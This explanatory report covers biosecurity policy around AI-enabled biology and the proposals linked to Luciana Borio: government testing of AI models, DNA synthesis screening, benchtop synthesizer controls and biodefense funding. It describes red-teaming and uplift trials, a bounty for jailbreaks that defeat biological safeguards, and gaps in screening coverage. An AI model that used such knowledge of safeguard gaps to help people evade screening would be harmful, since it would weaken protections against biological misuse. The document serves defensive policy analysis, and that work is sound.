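# Luciana Borio's proposals for oversight of AI-enabled biology and for biodefense

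## Who is Luciana Borio, and what has she proposed?

Luciana Borio is an infectious disease physician who spent nearly two decades working on biodefense for the US government, preparing the country for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease. The proposals linked to her name concern AI that can help people do biology. Under them, the government would test what AI systems can do in biology, and companies that make DNA to order would check both the sequence and the customer before shipping, a practice known as synthesis screening. The proposals would also add controls at the other points where a design on a computer becomes physical material. They would put more public money into detecting outbreaks, rapid response and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment).

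It is unclear whether Borio has ever argued for this package in writing. Web searches found no testimony, article or speech by her on AI and biology, but they did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical journals, which may contain one. Without dated statements to compare, there is no way to tell whether she has changed her mind, and the arguments for the measures have to come from people who have made them publicly.

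### Career and affiliations

As an adviser to the Department of Health and Human Services from 2001 to 2008, Borio managed projects that modeled how a bioterrorist attack would affect civilians' health. The results informed which countermeasures the government bought. Such models typically assume the release of a pathogen and estimate how many people would fall ill and how quickly. The government can then use these estimates to set a target for how many doses to buy.

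In 2008 she moved to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Luciana L. Borio*, she was the FDA's assistant commissioner for counterterrorism policy from 2010 to 2017 and its acting chief scientist from 2015 to 2017. She then spent two years as director for medical and biodefense preparedness at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. There she worked on antimicrobial resistance and an executive order to modernize the country's influenza vaccines. From 2019 to 2021 she was a vice president at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that finds technology for the US intelligence agencies. In January 2020 she and Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, published an early warning about COVID-19, and at the end of that year she joined President-elect Biden's advisory board on the disease. She is now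 a senior fellow for global health at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, and still practices medicine part-time at Johns Hopkins.

Several of her current roles are directly relevant to her proposals. She is a venture partner at ARCH Venture Partners, a firm that funds young science companies. According to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Luciana Borio, MD*, she helps the firm develop investments in the manufacture of biological drugs, in clinical trials and in new therapies. Public spending on countermeasures could well go to companies of that kind, which gives her a financial interest, although she began working on countermeasures long before she joined the firm. The Council on Foreign Relations also lists her on the scientific advisory board of CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. She sits on the boards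 of Eagle Pharmaceuticals and of Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. She is also a trustee of Noblis, a nonprofit that does technical work for federal agencies, and consults for Goldman Sachs.

Borio also joined the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that began by working on nuclear weapons and now has a biological program as well. In NTI's *Luciana Borio, Federica Mogherini, Gustavo Zlauvinen Join NTI's Board of Directors*, its chief executive, Ernest Moniz, said he expected her to help guide that program. The program's work includes the Common Mechanism, software for screening DNA orders that NTI developed with advice from Emily Leproust and her colleagues at Twist Bioscience, a large maker of synthetic DNA. NTI's *NTI Welcomes Dr. Emily Leproust to Board of Directors* records both that help and her appointment to the same board.

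In June 2026 Leproust and NTI's current president, Christine Wormuth, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Borio's name does not appear on the list of signatories in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its absence is not strong evidence of her view either way, because board members do not automatically share an organization's position and people fail to sign letters for many reasons.

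### Who has made the case in public

Borio testified at five congressional hearings on Ebola, general preparedness and Zika between September 2014 and March 2016, years before ChatGPT was released. Two were before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. When that subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology on December 17, 2025, it heard from another physician, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) called for government evaluation of AI models and a law on gene synthesis, which together make up about half of Borio's package.

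Most of the rest appears in the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026). The commission, which is based at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a public meeting on AI and biological threats on June 4. It then made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its long-running plan for biodefense. It wants the country to invest in testing and safeguards for AI models, DNA screening that adapts as designs change, AI-assisted disease surveillance and diagnostics, and countermeasures. Its list also includes microbial forensics (establishing where an agent came from and who released it), the one item missing from the proposals linked to Borio.

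The premise that AI could help people make dangerous pathogens has support across party lines. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens." The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes that warning at the start of *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. People disagree about what to do, in large part because they have different kinds of AI in mind.

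### Language models and biological design tools

A large language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, learns mainly from text. Users ask it questions and get answers in ordinary words. In a laboratory, they might ask it to explain a paper, compare two methods, or guess why an experiment failed.

A biological design tool learns instead from the sequences of proteins and genomes and the measured shapes of molecules. The user specifies a property, such as a protein's ability to stick to a particular spot on a tumor cell, and the tool returns a sequence of letters that stand for the building blocks of a protein or of DNA. Someone without training in biology could do very little with that sequence.

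Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) explained early on why the difference matters for security. A language model can supply know-how that earlier weapons programs lacked, so it mainly affects how many people could attempt to cause harm. A design tool mostly helps people who are already skilled, and it might let them make something worse than they otherwise could, including pathogens more dangerous than any known so far. The distinction has held up well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a June 2025 roundtable of AI and biosecurity specialists, separates wider access from a possible increase in the worst potential harm, and CSIS divides the problem in much the same way.

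The two claims rest on different kinds of evidence, though. An experimenter can give some people a language model, withhold it from others, and measure the difference in how well they do at a harmless laboratory task, which researchers call uplift. The matching experiment for the ceiling would require building a more dangerous pathogen and testing it, which nobody can responsibly do. Claims about design tools therefore rely more on extrapolation from benign work.

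Regulators can use the number of calculations that went into training a model as a convenient test of whether it deserves scrutiny, since models with more training are generally more capable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* points out that a threshold set to cover leading chatbots may miss design tools. These tools have a narrower job and narrower data, so a very capable one can take far less computing to train. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this by setting a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

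It is unclear how long the distinction between the two kinds of tool will stay useful. Scientists already combine them in drug design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). If a language model can choose a design tool, run it and explain the results, then using the tool no longer requires a specialist, and it is much less reassuring that the tool "mostly helps people who are already skilled". Sandbrink anticipated this in 2023 and considered the combination worse than either kind of tool alone, because it could increase both the maximum possible harm and the number of people able to cause it.

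Harvard's Belfer Center treats the lowering of barriers as the immediate problem, because language models can substitute for tacit knowledge that people used to gain only through years of lab work. It considers AI-assisted design of pathogens the highest-consequence threat, but a long-term one. That ordering seems right to me on present evidence, though long-term developments in this field tend to arrive earlier than expected.

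### From a design to a physical thing

All of this software produces information, and a sequence on a screen cannot infect or cure anyone. Somebody has to turn it into actual DNA or RNA, usually by ordering it from a company and sometimes by making it in their own laboratory on a benchtop synthesizer. Somebody then has to put that material into cells, check whether the cells make the intended product, and test whether the product works in a living organism. A useful drug must also go through animal studies, human trials and manufacturing. A weapon would also need production and delivery, and people have failed at both.

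Most designs fail. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used an AI model of genomes to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They made roughly 300 of the designs as DNA and tested them on *E. coli*, and 16 produced working viruses. The result is remarkable, but about 95 percent of the designs failed, even though the virus is tiny, very well studied and grows overnight in a dish. The researchers had to make all of the roughly 300 designs to learn which 16 worked.

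Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026) points out that a virus that attacks bacteria is also many steps away from one that attacks people. One expert in the article agrees that there are many barriers but is not reassured. Given how many people now work on these things, he asks, what are the chances "that no one will succeed in the next five years?"

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 90 percent with a hundred attempts and about 37 percent with a thousand. So the argument is sound as far as it goes, but its force depends on what counts as an attempt. Nearly all the people who now design proteins and viruses with AI want medicines or papers, and they belong in *n* only if the worry is an accident. The number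 who want to do harm is surely far smaller, but nobody knows it. Better tools would raise *p* for both groups.

The controls in these proposals matter less for states with their own laboratories and trained staff. Such states gain little from a chatbot's advice on technique, so design tools matter more to them, and they don't need to order DNA from companies that check customers. Axios quotes an assessment that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents.

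### Where each measure acts

The Belfer Center describes the risk as layers (AI models, biological datasets and manufacturing) that are each useful alone and together turn a digital design into a physical product. The proposals linked to Borio roughly cover the steps from design to product, as well as what comes after.

The first step is to test a model before its public release, so that a developer or government can learn what it is able to do. But testing covers only the models that somebody submits or thinks to examine, and a small university group can train a design tool that no regulator knows about.

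DNA orders are a better place to look because, as the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out, they show what someone wants and who wants it. This is true whichever AI model, if any, produced the design. People who agree on little else about AI could therefore sign the June letter, which says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI." A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it, so the machines need controls of their own.

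Laboratories that do experiments for others are another checkpoint, but a rather informal one at present, because they largely use their own judgment in deciding whether to run an experiment for a customer, human or software. A scientist in the Axios piece hopes that physical laboratories will refuse to let AI systems "do arbitrary things that nobody understands."

Detection, countermeasures and rapid response take effect last, once people are already falling ill. They are the only part of the package that would help against a state program, a laboratory accident or a natural epidemic, and the part closest to Borio's career. They also take a long time to build. The Institute for Progress expects that an attack in the near future would lead to a repeat of the COVID-19 response, with lockdowns and a long wait for vaccines and drugs. It values controls on DNA chiefly because they allow time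 to prepare a better response.

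## How should government test what AI can do in biology?

Borio's closest public comments on this question come from *Unlocking Biotech's Potential*, an episode of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast The Interconnect released on March 27, 2025. When the host asked which principles should guide the handling of biotechnology's risks, she put understanding the risks first. She then warned against overregulating science and said that guardrails are "simply speed bumps" for people intent on harm. She spoke about AI as an aid to drug development and health care, but did not mention government testing or President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

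Borio's remarks support testing, since a government can hardly see a risk clearly if it has never measured it. But they also give a reason to doubt tests that a model must pass before release. Such tests are guardrails, and she doubts that guardrails do much against the people who pose the greatest threat.

### What the 2023 order required

Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023 (White House, 2023), was mostly about measurement. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, would write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had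 to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

A company had to report the tests it ran, but the reporting section set no pass mark and gave Commerce no power to hold back a model that did badly.

The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. From this thousandfold difference, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology inferred in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that biological models would get more oversight than general-purpose ones. That is right for two models of equal size, but a design tool trained with 10^22 operations would have been exempt, however worrying its output.

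Several other provisions concerned research into the risk itself:

- The Department of Energy had to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce biological and other threats.
- The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend rules to the president.
- The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

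The order also made federal research money conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

Agencies finished part of this work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a Homeland Security fact sheet from April 2024 and a report on AI and these weapons made public that June. The White House's national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), fulfilled another section of the order. The government also published a DNA screening framework in 2024.

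President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. The screening framework lasted longer, but in May 2025 another order required officials to revise or replace it, according to an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service report. A new policy in November 2026 again tied screening to research funding.

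### How a biological evaluation works

Before the revocation, CSET asked what framework experts would use to compare biological risk with and without AI, and evaluators still disagree. They have three main methods, which differ widely in cost and in how directly they measure the risk.

The cheapest kind of test is a knowledge test. Specialists write questions about laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed and what to change, and score a model's answers against an answer key. They often compare the model's score with those of human experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, runs one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Once the questions exist, evaluators can test every new model within days.

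In *Five Things*, the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026) reports that Jasper Götting of SecureBio places such tests in the middle of a hierarchy of evidence. They are more rigorous than reasoning from first principles and cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas a laboratory trial of adequate size costs millions. Götting concedes that a multiple-choice benchmark measures something, but not obviously whether a person could make a working pathogen, which is what matters.

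Expert red-teaming is more open-ended. A specialist talks with a model for hours, follows up on its answers, and judges whether they would help someone with bad intentions. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes one tester, David Relman, who has advised the federal government on biological threats. He was so shaken by a chatbot's answers that he took a walk to clear his head. The chatbot's developer later added safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient.

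A session like that can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to write a question about. But an expert can use his own knowledge to recognize good advice, and the session has no comparison group to show what a novice would do with that advice or what the novice would have found in a library.

A controlled trial makes that comparison, so it measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without AI on harmless tasks that require the same skills as the dangerous ones. Graders then score the results without knowing who had AI. Götting thinks only one trial so far, by a group called Active Site, is large enough to count. He treats the cheaper tests as a way to monitor new models between trials, because developers release models much faster than anyone can run a laboratory study.

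All of these methods can measure both what a model can do with its safeguards off and whether a user can get past those safeguards. Executive Order 14110 kept the two separate by counting a model as potentially dangerous even if its developer had added protections. A government test should do the same, because a model that passes only with its safeguards on would no longer pass if someone removed them.

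### Why a high score is not the same as success in the laboratory

A calculation with invented figures shows how far the two findings can diverge. Suppose a harmless laboratory project has two planning steps and three hands-on steps, a novice must get all five right, and success at one step does not affect the others. Alone, the novice has a 50 percent chance of getting each planning step right and a 40 percent chance for each hands-on step. With a model that answers 90 percent of planning questions correctly, the novice's chance at each planning step rises to 90 percent.

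| Invented case | Each planning step | Each hands-on step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 40% | 0.5² × 0.4³ = 1.6% |
| AI helps with planning only | 90% | 40% | 0.9² × 0.4³ = 5.2% |
| AI also coaches at the bench | 90% | 60% | 0.9² × 0.6³ = 17.5% |

In the second row, the model has an excellent test score and more than triples the rate of success, but about 95 novices in 100 still fail. Both "the AI triples the risk" and "the AI leaves nearly everyone failing" would be fair descriptions of this result. The third row is much worse, but evaluators could not distinguish it from the second with a test of planning knowledge.

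The example also shows why good trials are so expensive. With 100 people in each group, researchers would expect about two successes without AI and five with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. They would need roughly 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. A smaller trial could find "no significant uplift" even if AI did help.

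Much of the argument among specialists is about the hands-on column. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so give false comfort. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The example shows that amateurs don't always fail, but it is a single case from chemistry, chosen because it succeeded, and we can learn little from it about how many others tried something similar and gave up.

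The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes nearly the opposite view, that written instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to be enough because laboratory work is physical and hard to automate. But it adds that more interactive teaching, along with standardized and automated laboratories, might make this less of an obstacle. On this view, AI has probably not reached the third row of the table, but it could. That seems the better reading of the evidence, and it means that evaluators should spend more of their money on bench work and less on new sets of questions.

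### Who does the testing now

The federal body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In March 2025, when the Biden order had been revoked and the institute's future was in doubt, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the administration to have the institute "or its equivalent" develop ways to test models for biosecurity weaknesses, with the aim of setting standards. Developers have no general legal duty to take part in such testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of November 2026 Congress had passed no law creating broad powers to regulate AI, in biology or elsewhere.

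President Trump set up a federal review of advanced models in June 2026, but it addresses cyber risks rather than biological ones. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order specifies that this process does not authorize compulsory licensing. The order mentions neither biology nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it gives NIST only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and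 cybersecurity.

A biological version would need few new procedures, since the order already provides for classified benchmarks, confidentiality rules and a window before release. But the officials who run the cyber review are experts in breaking into computers, so the government would have to bring in virologists and laboratories.

For now, testing what AI can do in biology is largely up to the companies. The Congressional Research Service describes OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, which covers how the company assesses and reduces biological and other severe risks. OpenAI also offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. The bounty is a useful test of the safeguards, but it doesn't measure what someone who defeated them could do in a laboratory.

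Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test them for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A second part covers how society could withstand threats that these measures don't stop. The proposal goes well beyond Executive Order 14110, which never required developers to reduce the risks they reported.

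In October 2026 President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. But as Panjabi (2026) complains in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, the accord is voluntary and largely lets the companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

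### Should testing be mandatory?

Relman's experience is a good argument for government testing. He cannot reveal which chatbot alarmed him, because he signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The company chose the tester, decided what to fix and controlled what the public learned. A government tester could keep the hazardous details secret and still tell other developers, or Congress, that a problem exists. An essay in Time adds that companies lack classified intelligence about what states and terrorist groups are trying to do.

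The argument also applies to universities. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and his co-authors note in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect human research subjects or to handle live Ebola virus safely. They expect voluntary assessment of biological models to fall short because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, few model developers know much about biosecurity, and there is no standard way to do it.

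Skeptics reply that many AI designs fail, as most of the bacterial viruses did, and the Congressional Research Service tells Congress that such designs may pose no risk at all. These objections are a good reason to distrust tests done only on a computer, but they don't justify skipping tests altogether. They also apply less to language models, whose main contribution may be to help a novice work out why the last attempt failed. If a careful mandatory trial found no uplift, a developer would also have grounds to relax safeguards that now get in the way of legitimate biologists.

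The burden on research is a more serious objection, and the one closest to Borio's own warning. A university group with a new protein model usually can't afford the benchmarks and trials that a company spending billions on computing can, and a legal duty to run them might end the project. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have suggested a cheaper approach for such tools, which mattsbiodefense summarizes. A biological model usually has a specific purpose from the start, so funders can weigh its risks and benefits before anyone builds it, and most projects would need no further attention. Chatbots have to be tested after training because their dangerous abilities emerge without anyone intending them.

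It makes sense to require tests for the largest general models and early review for the few design tools with a worrying purpose. At present, the design tools get very little testing or review. The research group Epoch AI surveyed more than 1,100 biological models and found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5 percent of them.

Open models are the hardest case. Once a developer posts a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and no agency can recall the copies. A US law would also have little force against developers abroad, so testing before release helps only when the developer is subject to the law. The government could still download other models and test them the day they appear. It would then learn how quickly it had to strengthen defenses that do not depend on the developer's cooperation, such as DNA screening and vaccine stocks.

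### From a law to a set of triggers

Nine days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Inglesby told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should build on the "strong foundation" it provided. Congress did not, and less than 15 months later a new president revoked the order, which he could do without Congress. This is a strong argument for putting a testing requirement into law.

Raj Panjabi, the top biosecurity official in the Biden White House, starts from a different problem. Officials often have the information but cannot agree whether it amounts to an emergency. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised him to wait, because his team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would be the signal to act,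 and hospital data from the area showed no unusual rise in cases.

Borio wants similar triggers for AI, each tied to an action. If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that once took expert judgment, independent evaluators should red-team models before release. If an AI-generated sequence of concern turns up in a DNA order or an automated laboratory, design tools should include watermarking and tracing. If there is proof that AI has substantially reduced the need for hands-on experience, screening should be widened wherever designs become physical material.

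Panjabi takes the same approach to five cases, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, in which people misused its models for biology. One case involved a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the company described the people as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. Panjabi asks what the AI could and could not help such a person do. A list of banned accounts doesn't show that, and it can't show uplift either, because it has no comparison group.

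The weakness in his plan is that, with AI, several of the actions meant to follow a trigger are needed to detect it. In Cambodia, by contrast, hospitals were already collecting the data that would have activated the trigger. Without independent testing, nobody may learn that novices are solving expert problems, and without tracing, a DNA supplier may have no way to know that AI designed a sequence. Testing and tracing therefore have to come first, and the triggers should determine later actions, such as delaying a release or restricting access.

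The triggers also need numerical thresholds. Epidemiologists can look for "sustained human-to-human transmission", but experts could disagree about whether AI has "substantially" reduced the need for experience. Congress could require an agency to specify the harmless task, the kind of participant and the size of the increase before each trial begins. If the agency chose a doubling in novices' success rate, for example, it would also have to decide in advance whether a best estimate of more than double is enough, or whether the whole margin of error must lie above double. In small trials, that choice could easily determine whether the trigger is ever met.

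## How would controls on DNA orders and synthesis machines work?

Borio called guardrails "simply speed bumps". She was talking about biotechnology in general, but the phrase also suits DNA order screening fairly well. A supplier that checks its orders can slow down someone who has a design but no means of making it. The supplier can also give investigators a name, a date and a sequence to work from.

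Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, produced the design, so it covers models that government tests miss. The danger also predates these models. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, two decades before ChatGPT.

AI makes the problem more urgent, partly because programming agents can join design, analysis and synthesis into one workflow, as Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes. The paper calls for controls at several points, not only on the most advanced models, and describes DNA screening as one of the most effective defenses available in the near term.

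Still, screening does not stop people who can alter a pathogen without buying synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in Science.

### One order, from request to delivery

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a university laboratory is developing a blood test for a disease caused by a bacterium on the federal list of regulated agents. It orders the gene for one of the bacterium's surface proteins. The gene is about 900 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long and can't cause disease by itself.

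The supplier's software compares each stretch of the order with a database of known sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) describes how this worked under the 2024 federal framework, which had suppliers examine every window of 200 nucleotides. A window counted as a sequence of concern if its best match was a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Without that exception, the software would flag many genes that dangerous bacteria share with harmless relatives. Suppliers could also exempt sequences that matched but posed no known risk. The gene in this example matches and has no exemption, so the software flags it.

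The supplier also checks that the customer's institution exists, that the customer works there, and that the delivery address makes sense. The buyer may not be the person who will use the DNA. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that federal guidance from 2023 therefore recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern, including end users.

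A biologist at the supplier then reviews the match and considers whether the order fits the laboratory's work. She might write to ask the laboratory what the gene is for. In this case the answer is easy to confirm, so she approves the order. If the answer made no sense, she would refuse the order and report the customer.

The supplier keeps a record whatever she decides. The signatories of the June open letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation helped organize, want suppliers to store sequence data as well as orders. Investigators could then trace a threat that the initial check missed, even if no sequence looked worrying on its own. The signatories also expect people to be less inclined to misuse an order they know is traceable.

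### What false alarms cost

Most of the expense of screening comes from harmless orders. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier fills 100,000 orders a year and one comes from someone who means harm. If the software flags that order and 1 percent of the harmless ones, the supplier gets about 1,001 flags, of which about 1,000 are false alarms.

A match is therefore very weak evidence that a customer is dangerous, so the supplier also has to check the customer. If a quick check clears 95 percent of the false alarms, about 50 remain for a proper investigation.

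If each of the 1,000 reviews takes an hour of a specialist's time at $100, the supplier spends $100,000 a year, or only $1 per order. But laboratories that study dangerous pathogens place nearly all the orders that trigger false alarms. If they account for 2,000 of the 100,000 orders, the software flags about half of their orders. A three-day delay each time would be a real nuisance for these laboratories, many of which are working on vaccines and diagnostic tests.

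A small supplier with 2,000 orders a year would see only about 20 false alarms at the same rate, but it would still need the software and somebody qualified to read the results. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the US third-party screening industry, which could spread those fixed costs over many suppliers.

The false-alarm rate also matters to the police. Under the national policy of November 2026, screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier in this example would send about 1,000 reports a year if it had to report every match, nearly all of them about honest scientists, but closer to 50 if it reported only the cases not cleared by a first review. NIST, which has to standardize the reporting procedures, should decide early which cases must be reported.

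### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

Companies started screening DNA orders before the government asked them to. According to Epstein and colleagues, private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009, synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

HHS issued voluntary guidance in 2010, but only for suppliers of double-stranded DNA. It published a broader version in October 2023. The notice in the Federal Register (2023) explains that laboratories can now convert RNA to DNA and back, so it makes little sense to screen only one of them. HHS also cited the spread of benchtop synthesizers. The new guidance recommended that manufacturers build in a check for sequences of concern before the machine makes anything.

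None of this was binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) put the funding condition from Executive Order 14110 into practice and covered purchases of benchtop synthesizers as well as DNA. Enforcement was weak because a manufacturer could attest to its own compliance in a statement on its website or in a letter to the customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Manufacturers*, 2024).

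The funding condition took effect in late April 2025, according to a notice from Rutgers University. About a week later, on May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days, until early August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. The White House missed that deadline by 15 months. Throughout that time, universities and suppliers knew the framework would change but not what would replace it, which made it a poor basis for investing in new software.

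### The national policy of November 2026

The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027.

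To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of qualifying suppliers. CITI, which trains university staff in research rules, describes the main change as a move from self-attestation to verification.

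NIST gets most of the technical work:

- It writes the standards for screening and for verifying screeners.
- It maintains both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.
- It red-teams screeners and suppliers, which means placing realistic test orders to see whether they catch them.

A single list should make results more consistent across suppliers. But a mistake in NIST's list would affect every company that uses it, so the red-teaming will have to test the list as well as the companies.

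The new policy is much stricter about benchtop synthesizers. The 2024 framework covered the sale of a machine, but owners could then use it largely as they liked. Now the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. Gronvall objects that these rules apply only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones, but does not require it. Laboratories keep equipment for years, so older machines will probably be replaced slowly.

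A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. It may also be liable under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, so universities have a strong reason to take purchasing decisions away from individual laboratories. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects university biosafety officers to have a lot of extra work.

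NIST may not be able to keep up. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Science that the agency has a lot to do in very little time, with no guarantee of the money. He still considers the shift from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But if a lack of funding delays NIST's verification of screeners, researchers may find in October 2027 that few suppliers qualify, and the policy could hurt research before it does much for security.

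### Designs that stay on the computer

Executive Order 14292 also led to a separate policy on dangerous experiments, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for some research, including what it calls dangerous gain-of-function work, which broadly means making a pathogen more harmful. The policy is dated July 20, 2026, and takes effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

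For AI, the policy focuses on the physical step, much as the screening rules do. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy covers plans to create or modify an agent that came out of computer research, if the agent would meet the definition of dangerous gain of function. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even building software that could design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country or other entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House still wants officials to watch how the dangers from AI develop.

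This is a sensible place to draw the line because many AI designs never work. It spares people who only build models, and it stops the project before anyone makes the agent. But a scientist has to judge beforehand whether an untested design would be dangerous, and may have only the computer's prediction to go on. Infectious disease experts object more broadly that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

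### The buyers and sellers outside the rules

The largest gap in the screening policy is that it covers only purchases made with federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will apply the same checks to every customer, and large ones may well do so because running two systems is inconvenient. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen, and it can charge less than competitors that do.

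Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This matters because someone who means harm will look for those suppliers. The new public list of Adherent Suppliers makes that search easier, even though a company that isn't on the list may still screen. That is a good reason to make screening universal.

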